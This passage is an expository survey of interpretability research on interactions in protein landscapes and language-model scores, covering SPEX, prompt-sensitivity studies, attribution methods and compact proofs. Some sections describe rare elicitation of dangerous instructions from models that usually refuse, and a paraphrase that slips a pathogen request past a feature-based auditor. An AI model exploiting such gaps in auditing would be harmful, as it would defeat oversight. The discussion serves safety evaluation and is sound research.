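A curved readout can also produce large-scale structure that seems to come from many interactions. Poelwijk and colleagues studied the 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations that separate a red fluorescent protein from a blue one. Most combinations didn't work well in either color, and the working ones formed two groups with only a narrow connection between them. The researchers attributed this bottleneck to interactions between mutations.

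Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits*, reproduced the bottleneck without epistasis in the underlying trait. Their model adds up the effects of mutations at 500 sites into one trait $E$ and passes it through two steep sigmoids. The protein is blue if $E$ is above a cutoff, red if $E$ is below minus that cutoff, and nonfunctional in between. A path that avoids nonfunctional proteins has to cross the gap in a single mutation, and few mutations are large enough. After they adjusted the model so that its starting and ending proteins carried a few large mutations among many small ones, nearly every simulated landscape had a single variant through which all such paths must pass.

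The rule "works in one color or the other" needs a score of degree 2, such as $E^2$ minus the square of the cutoff. The effects of all 500 sites sum to zero here, so reversing every site reverses the sign of $E$, and a variant and its reversal either both work or both fail. A linear score cannot produce such a rule, for the same reason it cannot produce the exclusive-or.

A bottleneck is therefore not evidence that mutations interact in the underlying trait. Schulte and colleagues built the model to test what is sufficient to produce a bottleneck, not to fit the experiment, and their result does not show whether the fluorescent protein's underlying trait is additive. They describe the relative importance of the two kinds of epistasis as intensely debated.

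#### A short list can still be hard to find

Even if Park and colleagues are right about the score, finding its terms can take a lot of data. In the set where only 81 antibody variants bind detectably, ten separate effects account for 90% of the variance, but identifying them took measurements of more than 16,000 random variants. In another set of the same size, almost no variants are at a limit, and measuring 99 was enough. A reading at the lower limit is less informative than one inside the range because it shows only that the score is below a certain value, not what the score is.

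## Interactions measured in language models

Geneticists build protein variants to see how mutations combine. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a prompt, and each variant takes only one run of the model. They divide the prompt into $n$ parts, such as words or sentences, replace some of them with a placeholder token, and record one number from the model's output. Let $x_i$ be +1 if part $i$ is kept and −1 if it is replaced. The recorded number is then a function of $n$ two-valued inputs, so it has a Fourier expansion.

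In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" turns a positive review into a negative one. A method that credits each word separately has to count both "never" and "fails" as positive. An expansion can instead include a term for the pair.

The researchers choose which parts of the prompt to hide, usually hiding each one with probability 1/2. The fair-coin assumption therefore holds by design, although it fails for features in ordinary text. But the expansion describes how the model behaves on one prompt with about half of its parts missing, which is unusual text.

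### How SPEX finds the large terms

Fitting a coefficient for every possible interaction works only for short prompts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles longer prompts by carefully designing the masks, which are the patterns of which parts of the prompt to hide. Its algorithm assumes that only a few coefficients are large and identifies them in four steps.

The first step sorts all possible products of inputs into groups, using eight random sets of words. Switching a set hides its visible words and shows its hidden ones. Starting from the full prompt, the 256 ways to choose which sets to switch give 256 masks. Two products take the same value on all of these masks if, for each set, both contain an odd number of its words or both contain an even number. Such products belong to the same group, so a small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, each adding up the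 coefficients of all the products in one group.

If only a few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one of them. With 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its group. SPEX groups the coefficients three times, using new random sets each time, which raises the chance that a large coefficient is alone at least once to about 97%.

The second step identifies the words in a group's large term. SPEX switches one more set of words in all 256 masks and runs the model again. This reverses the sign of a term that contains an odd number of words from the extra set and leaves other terms unchanged, so each extra set reveals one bit about the term. If every term were a single word, ten extra sets would be enough for 1,023 words. Each word would have a binary number, and each set would contain the words with a 1 in a particular digit, so the ten signs would give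 the digits of the word's number.

Terms with several words need more bits. SPEX takes its extra sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. For a prompt of up to 973 words, 50 extra sets can identify a term of up to five words. Smaller terms in the same group add noise that can make some signs wrong, and the code can partly correct these errors. The basic decoder always works when the number of words in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. A refined decoder, which also tries the most likely alternative readings, can sometimes do better.

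In the third step, SPEX estimates the coefficient of each term it found and subtracts that term from its group in each of the three groupings. This can leave only one large term in a group that previously had more than one, so the algorithm runs the decoder again and repeats the process until it finds no new terms.

Finally, the terms and their coefficients form a polynomial that predicts the output for any mask. Kang and colleagues test it on 10,000 random masks per prompt and report the $R^2$. Explaining the output on a single prompt of 467 to 973 words takes 39,168 runs of the model, because the method uses three groupings, 256 masks for each grouping, and 51 versions of each mask (the original and 50 switched ones).

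### What the fits show

Kang and colleagues used three datasets. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 movie reviews as positive or negative, and the parts were words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions from each of the other two, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the parts were sentences. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and the parts were words.

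| Task and length | Single effects only | Single effects and pairs | SPEX | Terms in the SPEX fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| Reviews, 512–1,013 words | 0.61 | – | 0.73 | 86 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 | 36 |
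| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |

The first three columns of numbers are average $R^2$ values. A dash means that fitting all the pairs took too much computation.

For a review of several hundred words, fewer than 100 of the $2^{500}$ or more possible terms explain almost three quarters of the variation in the score. The fit gets worse as reviews get longer, and we can't tell why from the table. The unexplained variation may lie in many small terms that the algorithm missed, since it uses 768 groups at any length, or in high-order terms that the decoder can't recover.

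Kang and colleagues report that most of the interactions have fewer than five parts, and they built the decoder around five for that reason. This setting makes larger interactions hard to find, so the fitted terms are low-order partly because of the method.

The short prompts allow a separate check, because one can fit every term up to a given order without a decoder. By Parseval's identity, the $R^2$ of the best fit up to order $d$ is the share of the variance at levels 1 to $d$. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, this $R^2$ is 0.84 for single effects, 0.96 with pairs, 0.99 with triples and 1.00 with fourth-order terms. The score of these reviews is therefore of low degree, apart from a remainder too small to show at two decimal places.

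For HotpotQA prompts of 8 to 15 sentences, fits with effects up to first, second, third and fourth order explain 38%, 63%, 77% and 84% of the variance in the model's score. Some of the remaining variance, about a sixth, may be error in the fits. In a large majority vote, single effects explain 64% of the variance in the decision. So a language model's score can have a larger share of its variance in interactions than a decision that comes from a plain sum, as one would expect of a number that depends on the prompt through many layers of cutoffs.

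### Which number the fits describe

All of these results are about scores. For the reviews, Kang and colleagues recorded the logit of the positive class. For the questions, they had the model answer the full prompt, then recorded the average log-probability it gave that answer's tokens under each masked prompt. This average equals the negative logarithm of the perplexity.

This second scalar differs from a logit in two ways. It is a log-probability, so softmax can add interactions to it. It is also computed for a fixed answer, so the model picks no tokens and there are no thresholds between the steps of generated text. If hiding a sentence would lead the model to a different answer, the log-probability falls, but the new answer isn't recorded.

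In a case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and the person at the lever would have to strain to pull it. They asked GPT-4o mini to judge the statement that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. They recorded the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", which equals the difference between the two logits. The sign of this number shows which of the two answers is more likely, but they fitted the number itself. They found a fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model toward the wrong answer, and they suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem.

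### Using the fact that interactions are nested

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per prompt takes too much compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by about a factor of ten by using the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too.

To measure this, they took the $k$ largest terms of a fit, removed one part at a time from each, and calculated how often the smaller term was also among the $k$ largest. In 20 examples of movie reviews and 20 of image captions, fitted with SPEX to an $R^2$ above 0.9, this happened more than 80% of the time.

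Decision trees suit this pattern. A tree splits the data on one part at a time, always choosing the split that reduces the error most, so it can reach a three-way interaction through the effect of one word and then of a pair. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits a sum of many small trees to the outputs. It then reads the Fourier expansion off the trees. If a tree first splits on part $i$, and the subtrees for visible and hidden have the expansions $A$ and $B$, the whole tree is

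$$\frac{A+B}{2}+x_i\,\frac{A-B}{2}.$$

Applying this from the leaves upward gives the exact expansion, whose degree is at most the depth of the tree. About 200 of these terms are enough to match the accuracy of the full list.

For a prompt with 100 parts, the experiments used between about 1,300 and 5,300 masks, while SPEX at its full setting would need 31,488. The fits were roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than fits with single effects only, over four datasets with up to 512 parts per input. Total time fell by a factor of about 3 for DistilBERT and about 5 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. These savings were smaller than the reduction in runs because fitting the trees also takes time.

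Butler and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial function made of ten random five-way interactions with no smaller interactions inside them, and the trees did badly. So the method can miss an interaction that has no smaller ones among the same inputs. A prompt that triggers a behavior only when several words are present could be an example, if the effect of each word alone is too small to notice.

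The evidence for nesting comes from scores, and decisions may not be nested. The three-person vote, for example, has a large three-way interaction but no pairwise ones. A tree could still learn that vote by splitting on one voter at a time, because each voter has a separate effect. It could not start this way on parity, where no single input has an effect of its own.

### Sparse AND and OR interactions

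Another line of work writes the output as a sum of AND and OR terms. An AND term adds a fixed amount to the score when all of its words are visible, and an OR term adds a fixed amount when at least one of them is. The AND terms alone are the expansion in the 0/1 coding. To find the effect of a set $S$, one adds up the outputs for all the subsets of $S$ with alternating signs:

$$I_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T),$$

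where $v(T)$ is the model's output when only the words in $T$ are visible.

The number of interactions also depends on which kinds of term are allowed. If any one of ten words is enough to raise the score by a fixed amount, a single OR term describes the effect, while AND terms need all 1,023 non-empty groups of the ten words. Similarly, a rule that outputs yes only if all ten inputs are yes can be written as one AND term plus a constant, but its Fourier expansion has 1,024 terms.

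The informative finding in this line of work is that most of the interaction terms are close to zero. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) choose ten meaningful words from each prompt, which allows about 2,000 AND and OR terms, and find that only 50 to 150 of them matter. Papers in this area also emphasize that the terms reproduce the model's output on all $2^n$ masks, but this is not evidence about the model, because every function of $n$ two-valued inputs has an exact expansion into AND terms.

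#### Do different models use the same interactions?

Lou and colleagues compared models from several families, mostly with 7 to 15 billion parameters, on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. The score was the log-odds of a target token. They counted an interaction as shared between two models if it appeared in both and pushed the score in the same direction.

Each prediction had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 found in only one model. The shared interactions involved fewer words and had stronger effects. The positive and negative effects of the others largely canceled. For pairs of newer models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the combined net effects of shared and unshared interactions.

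The choice of target token probably contributes to this. For each pair of models, Lou and colleagues picked a token that both ranked highly, and two models that rank the same token highly are likely to share some of the reasons for it. The experiment did not test how much they would share on tokens where they disagree.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions during fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on examples of a task. Their scalar is the sum of the log-odds of the target answer's tokens. In roughly the first 1,000 training steps, fine-tuning mostly removed interactions that involved many words and canceled one another. The remaining interactions involved few words and mostly raised the score. With further training, new high-order interactions appeared that again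 canceled one another, while the gap between training and test loss widened.

#### The same answer from different interactions

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the strongest warning to anyone who wants to list a score's interactions. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The score is the log-odds of the correct answer's token, and the interactions are between words of the question and the options.

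When a format change altered the model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. In the example prompts where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions still reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

The summary measure divides the change in each interaction between the two formats by its average size in them, so it can't exceed 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the lowest score, which means its interactions changed on average as much as one that grows about 4.5-fold between formats. Fine-tuned models had steadier interactions than their base models, and larger models had steadier interactions than smaller ones. Including a few worked examples in the prompt also made interactions steadier.

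A model can reach the same decision through scores with different interactions, just as different weights can produce the same voting rule. A list of score interactions for one wording of a question may be wrong for another wording, even if the model behaves the same way for both.

Some of the instability may come from how interactions are measured. Qin and colleagues found that interactions of many words were the least stable, and the alternating sum explains this to some extent. A term with $k$ words combines $2^k$ outputs, so if a change of format shifts each output by a small independent amount, the term shifts by about $2^{k/2}$ times as much. This is a factor of 2 for a pair and 32 for ten words. Fitting OR terms and looking for a short list changes these factors but doesn't remove the problem. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion because small errors in the outputs stay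 small in its coefficients.

### The same token, measured three ways

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested whether the importance of prompt tokens depends on which scalar is explained: a token's logit, log-probability or probability. The test used OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The model answered 120 factual questions, and for each token of an answer, Nguyen ranked the prompt's tokens by importance once for each scalar.

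The rankings came from Integrated Gradients, which starts with every token's internal representation set to zero, moves in a straight line to the real prompt, and adds up how strongly the scalar responds to each token along the way. It gives each token one number and doesn't test for interactions.

| Scalars compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the five top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
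| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. For comparison, Nguyen also excluded the tokens that the model had already generated from receiving credit. The resulting ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with their original ranking, so changing the scalar affected the ranking about as much as this exclusion did.

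The lowest correlation is the most surprising, because the probability always rises when the log-probability does. The gradients of the three scalars explain it:

$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j,\qquad \nabla p_c=p_c\,\nabla\log p_c .$$

The log-probability differs from the logit because it subtracts an average over all the tokens in the vocabulary. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $p_c$, so at any single point the two gradients rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at many points along the path from an empty prompt to the real one, and the factor $p_c$ gives more weight to points where the answer is already likely. The two sums therefore reflect different parts of the path.

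Part of the disagreement may be numerical error. The credits should add up to the total change in the scalar, but for OLMoE the median gap was 47% of that change even with 200 points on the path, mostly because the model switches between subnetworks along the way. The rankings were still informative, because for 91% of the answer tokens, removing the top-ranked prompt tokens lowered the score more than removing tokens in random order. Nguyen used one model, short answers and one method, so the exact correlations may not hold for other models, longer answers or other methods.

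### Fits to the choice itself

None of these six papers fits an expansion to the model's final choice, coded as +1 or −1. Butler and colleagues came closest, by removing attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied 96 heads at a time, ran the model with 5,000 random subsets of them, and recorded its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. The share of the variation that came from interactions grew in the later layers, mainly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. When they used the fit to choose which heads to remove, the reduced models were more accurate on the remaining questions than those chosen with single effects only.

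Accuracy is an average of 120 thresholded outcomes, so its expansion is the average of their expansions. High-order terms that are positive for some questions and negative for others cancel in this average. The weight of accuracy at any level is therefore at most the average weight of the individual outcomes at that level, and it can be far lower. The experiment can't measure how much high-order weight a single answer has.

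The runs that produce a logit also show which token has the largest one, so researchers could fit both the logit and the model's choice of token on the same masks and compare them. In the trolley experiment, the sign of the recorded number already shows which answer the model prefers. The algorithm is the harder part, because SPEX relies on a few large terms, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail without them. A decision like a large majority vote spreads its interactions over a huge number of tiny terms, so SPEX would miss most of them.

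Measuring the noise sensitivity of the choice would still give an upper limit on the weight of high-order interactions without identifying them. If each part of a random mask changes state with probability 1/10 and the model's choice changes 5% of the time, interactions of order ten or higher hold at most about 12% of the weight. Testing ten thousand pairs of masks would take 20,000 runs, about half of what SPEX uses on one long prompt.

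## Should an enumeration cover scores or behavior?

Almost all the interactions that researchers have measured in language models are in scores, but a claim such as "this model never lies" is about decisions. A list of interactions meant to support that claim could cover scores, decisions, or both.

The argument for listing scores runs as follows:

1. The decision is a function of the scores.
2. The scores have low degree.
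3. The terms of a low-degree score are few enough to list.
4. So a list of the score's terms settles the decision.

A majority vote among 21 people shows the appeal of enumerating scores. The score has 21 weights, all equal to 1. One could instead describe the rule's behavior by listing its minimal winning sets, the groups whose yes votes are enough to win but would not be if any member left. Any 11 of the 21 voters form such a group, so there are 352,716 of them. The Fourier expansion is longer, with 1,048,576 terms, one for each group of odd size.

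One could object that "at least 11 yeses" describes the behavior in four words. But that phrase is the score together with its cutoff, and it works only because every vote counts the same. With 21 different weights there may be no such phrase, while the score still takes 21 numbers. (Majority is the extreme case, however. By Sperner's theorem, no rule on 21 inputs in which a yes never hurts can have more minimal winning sets.)

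The closest published statement of this view is broader. Olah repeats a suggestion from an earlier essay that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behavior down into statements about its circuits. That suggestion doesn't involve degree, but the list of score terms is short because their degree is low.

### Does the score fix the decision?

For a single choice by argmax, it does. The logits determine the winner, apart from ties.

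A model generates text one token at a time, using the same function to compute the scores at every step. A complete list of that function's terms, written in the tokens so far, therefore determines the whole answer, but finding the answer still requires running the steps. The low degree applies only to the scores at each step. In the staircase-light example, two linear steps produce an answer that no linear score of the prompt can match.

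Sampling differs from argmax because the scores determine only the probability of each token. Suppose a token's logit is always 10 below the top token's, and the top token has nearly all of the probability. Argmax never selects the lower token, but at temperature 1 it appears about once in 22,000 draws, so 100,000 draws have about a 99% chance of including it at least once. At temperature 0.5, it appears about once in 485 million draws.

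*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a whole sampled response to it shows a given behavior. Many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. For example, a request that a model refuses on most tries can sometimes get useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. The paper also found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Using 900 queries, it forecast the largest elicitation probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of its misuse forecasts.

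Most of these tests didn't wait for the bad response to appear. Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single run. Scores have an advantage over decisions here, because a record of refusals looks the same whether the harmful sentence has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

The drawback is that a behavior is usually not one sentence. If $S$ is the set of all responses that show it, its probability is

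$$P(S)=\sum_{y\in S}\;\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid \text{prompt},\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response $y$. Each product is easy to calculate, but the sum can run over more responses than any computer could go through. Jones and colleagues note that the probability of one sentence may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in some wording.

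The alternative is to sample until the behavior appears, which takes about $1/p$ tries for a behavior of probability $p$. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 million responses from a small language model to each of 20 prompts and checked them for seven simple behaviors, such as containing a profane word. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, with probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$, and tested methods that try to produce realistic examples with less compute. No method both used little compute and matched the true distribution closely. Writing a system prompt that encourages the behavior took little compute, but its results stopped improving while they were still far from the true distribution. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples came closer, but overtook the low-compute methods only after about a million runs of the model.

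The scores determine every probability, but listing the scores' terms doesn't solve the separate problem of adding up those probabilities to get the probability of a behavior.

### What a good average fit leaves open

The claim that scores have low degree is empirical, and the evidence for it is an average, such as the $R^2$ that Kang and colleagues report. We can't tell from a high $R^2$ alone how many decisions the fit gets wrong.

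Suppose the true and fitted scores are jointly Gaussian and the cutoff is at their mean. Their correlation is $\sqrt{R^2}$, and the decisions differ when the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. The wedge calculation for noisy majority votes gives the probability of this:

$$\Pr[\text{decisions differ}]=\frac{\arccos\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi}.$$

For $R^2=0.95$ the correlation is 0.975 and the angle is 12.9 degrees out of 180, so about 7% of decisions differ.

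| $R^2$ of the fitted score | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 7.2% |
| 0.99 | 3.2% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% |

The first row is the average fit that SPEX achieved for reviews of 512 words or more. The disagreement rate falls slowly because halving it requires cutting the unexplained variance by a factor of four.

A defender of scores can reply that nearly all the disagreements occur close to the cutoff. At $R^2=0.95$, the error has a standard deviation of 0.22, measured in standard deviations of the true score. Where the fitted score is 0.1 from the cutoff, the decisions differ about a third of the time. At 0.5 they differ 1.3% of the time, and at 1 about four times in a million. About 99% of the disagreements occur within 0.5 of the cutoff. A user could therefore rely on the fitted score where it is far from the cutoff and run the model itself on the rest.

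This reply is weaker for rare behaviors. If a yes requires a score two standard deviations above the mean, only 2.3% of inputs get a yes. The fitted score misses about a quarter of them, even though the share of decisions that differ falls from 7% to 0.9%.

The reply also depends on the errors following a bell curve, which nothing guarantees. Suppose the fit leaves out a term that adds a fixed amount to the score only when ten particular words are all visible. If a random mask shows each word with probability 1/2, all ten are visible in one mask out of 1,024. The term could raise the score by seven standard deviations there, and $R^2$ would still be 0.95. If the term needs twenty words, a test on 10,000 random masks has about a 1% chance of including one where it acts, and otherwise the test can't detect it. A safety researcher would most want to find this kind of term, but it can't be detected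 from the fitted margin.

A similar gap between average and worst cases appears in the features themselves. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examined sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate part of a layer's computation. Developers usually judge both kinds of stand-in network by how well they match the model on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff changed the text slightly and compared the 20 most active features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. In the worst layer for each of nine combinations of model and stand-in, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap between 0.27 and 0.70, and rewriting the whole sentence left between 0.05 and 0.38.

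In one example, the top features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen relate to the biological sense of "culture". After a small paraphrase, the top features relate to workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

Some of this instability comes from the underlying model rather than the stand-ins. In the same study, the model's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, some of the features should change too. But a list of feature interactions compiled on ordinary text may not apply to a paraphrase of that text, which matters because the claims in question are about all inputs.

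### When a complete list still gives no answer

If the fit were perfect and the list contained every term, a safety question would be whether any input pushes the score past its cutoff.

The maximum of a linear score is easy to find. The score is largest when each input takes the sign of its weight, so the maximum is the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, $-4+2x_1-x_2+0.5x_3$ can't exceed $-4+3.5=-0.5$, so with a cutoff of zero the answer is never yes.

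This method doesn't work with pairwise terms, because the best value for one input depends on the others. In the score $-x_1x_2-x_1x_3-x_2x_3$, each term equals 1 when its two inputs differ. Three inputs with two possible values can't all differ from one another, so the maximum is 1 rather than 3.

The same construction works for any network of points and connections. Each point $i$ has an input $x_i$, and each connection between points $i$ and $j$ contributes the term $-x_ix_j$ to the score. Assigning +1 or −1 to every input splits the points into two groups. A connection between the groups adds 1 to the score, and a connection within a group subtracts 1. Maximizing the score therefore means finding the split with the most connections between the groups. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands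 of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Optimization becomes much harder between degree 1 and degree 2. *Particle algorithms for optimization on binary spaces* (2011) calls optimizing a first-order function of binary inputs trivial, and a general second-order one NP-hard. *Exact algorithms for quadratic optimization over roots of unity* (2025) states that the second-order problem is NP-hard for inputs of +1 or −1. Yasuoka (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Quadratic Unconstrained Binary Optimization*, more precisely classifies the problem as being as hard as the traveling salesman problem when the coefficients can be integers of any size. If every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, it is still as hard as finding the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network.

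A quadratic score of 1,000 inputs has at most 500,501 coefficients. A person reading one per second could finish in six days and still not know whether any combination of input values passes the threshold.

#### Linear scores with rivals or restrictions

Linear logits don't always avoid the difficulty, because argmax compares several of them at once. Let each feature $i$ have a whole number $a_i$, let $s$ be the sum of the $a_i$ for the features that are present, and let $t$ be a whole number. If three outputs have logits $t-s$, $1/2$ and $s-t$, the middle output wins exactly when $s=t$. It can therefore win for some input exactly when some of the $a_i$ add up to $t$. With the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14, it can win for $t=17$ but not for $t=16$.

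This is the subset sum problem, which is also NP-hard. When the numbers are small, a computer can solve it by keeping a table of the totals it can reach, so it is hard only when the numbers are very large. With many rivals, the problem is hard even if all the weights are small, because the two-valued inputs must satisfy many inequalities at once. Grivas and colleagues could answer the corresponding question for the last layer of a language model with a linear program because they allowed the embedding to take any real values.

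Restrictions on the inputs have the same effect as rivals. Features inside a model can't occur in every combination, so the highest-scoring combination may be one that no text produces. The task is then to maximize a linear score over only the combinations that satisfy certain constraints. Yasuoka's hardness proof starts from this problem, with linear constraints, and turns each constraint into a quadratic penalty.

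#### How much the hardness matters

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many particular scores are manageable. A computer can check all 2,097,152 input combinations of a 21-input score. If a quadratic score takes inputs of +1 or −1 and the coefficient on every pair is zero or positive, a standard network-flow method finds its maximum quickly for any number of inputs.

There is also some evidence from language models. To find the parts of a prompt whose removal changes the output most, Butler and colleagues had to optimize their fitted score over all ways of removing a given number of parts. This is a hard combinatorial problem for an arbitrary function. Their score was a low-degree polynomial with few terms, and both properties helped them write the problem as an integer linear program, which took negligible time to solve compared with running the model.

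A complete list of coefficients can sometimes provide a quick proof that no input gets a yes, without finding the exact maximum score. The constant plus the absolute values of all the other coefficients is an upper limit on the score, whatever its degree. If that limit is below the cutoff, no input gets a yes. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. In the three-term example, the limit is 3 but the actual maximum is 1, so the test works only if the cutoff is above 3.

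### The case for listing behavior

The claim that a model will never lie is about the model's behavior, not its scores. Olah adds that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, though it is unclear how to capture that in a definition.

A score means little without its cutoff. A logit of 7 is the largest if all the others are 6, but not if one of them is 8. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the top token nor any probability, even if the amount depends on the input. If a network added $5x_1x_2x_3$ to all of its logits, an enumeration of any one logit's terms would include a large three-way interaction that has no effect on the model's output. Enumerating the difference between each logit and a reference token's logit removes such shared terms.

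A harder problem is that many behaviors have no logit. Lying isn't a token, so scoring it requires constructing a score, for instance by training a classifier on examples, and any guarantee is then about the classifier. Xun and colleagues point out that most behaviors are naturally binary. An agent either tries to hack a website or does not, and a graded signal of how close it came needs careful design for each behavior.

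Score interactions can also change when the behavior doesn't. In Qin and colleagues' example prompts, reformatting multiple-choice questions substantially changed most of the important interactions, even where the model gave the same answer. An enumeration of behavior would show no change in those cases.

The main drawback of enumerating behavior is the length of the list. Chow's theorem reduces this problem for the 21-person vote, because 22 of its million terms determine all the rest. But predicting an outcome from those 22 terms requires first finding a score that fits them.

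Enumerating behavior also discards the margin, which for rare behaviors means discarding their probability. If a model shows no sign of a behavior in 10,000 sampled responses, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 5%. Jones and colleagues note that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At 3 in 10,000, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. Only the probabilities could show whether the actual rate is close to 3 in 10,000.

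### Listing terms and bounding the margin

The two approaches can be combined. Let $p$ be the true score and $\hat p$ the part that the enumeration covers, and suppose they provably differ by at most $\delta$ on every input. Then $\hat p$ gives the right decision wherever $|\hat p(x)|>\delta$. If the maximum of $\hat p$ is below $-\delta$, the answer is never yes.

Suppose the score in the 21-person vote also contains an interaction for each of the 1,330 groups of three voters. If the absolute values of the interaction coefficients add up to less than 1, the 21 votes alone give the same decision as the full score on every input, because the vote total is always at least 1 away from zero. An upper bound below 1 on that sum is enough to establish this, without knowing the individual coefficients.

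If the limit is 2 instead, the 705,432 votes with a margin of 1, a third of all inputs, remain undecided. Someone would have to examine them another way, for example by running the system on each one. The share of close votes shrinks as the number of voters grows, but their number increases exponentially, so handling them separately works only for small systems or for scores that rarely come near the cutoff.

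An $R^2$ can't determine $\delta$, as the ten-word trigger shows. A random sample of inputs can't determine it either, unless something is known about the inputs outside the sample. A limit that holds on every input has to be derived from the network's weights.

#### Proofs from a network's internals

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived limits of this kind for 151 very small one-layer transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. An answer is correct when the logit of the true maximum is higher than every other logit, so correctness depends on margins. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

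The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Proofs that need less computation use knowledge of how the network works, and assume the worst possible value for anything that knowledge doesn't explain.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
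| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that attention takes weighted averages. Gross and colleagues show that the network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler sequences, each made from at most three different numbers in that input. Checking those sequences takes about four million times less computation than running every input. However, the proof does not cover 4.7% of inputs, or nearly 800,000, although the network gets almost all of those right.

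The last two rows show how easily a worst-case bound loses accuracy. Suppose a score is the sum of $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ is either 5 or −5. The sum is always zero, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gives a lower bound of −10, because it uses $y = -5$ in the first part and $y = 5$ in the second. The refinement moves most of what depends on the shared variable into one part before taking the worst cases. It adds almost no computation, and removing it cuts the guaranteed accuracy in half.

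These losses accumulate in the larger calculation. One of the network's components is a product of four matrices, and a simple approximation to the whole product is accurate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

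#### Later proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* treats this method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation by how tight the guarantee is and how short the proof is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) graded explanations this way for networks trained to combine the elements of a group, a family of tasks that includes addition modulo 113. The proofs succeeded for a large share of the networks. The failed proofs were also informative, because many of those networks turned out not to work as the explanation proposed.

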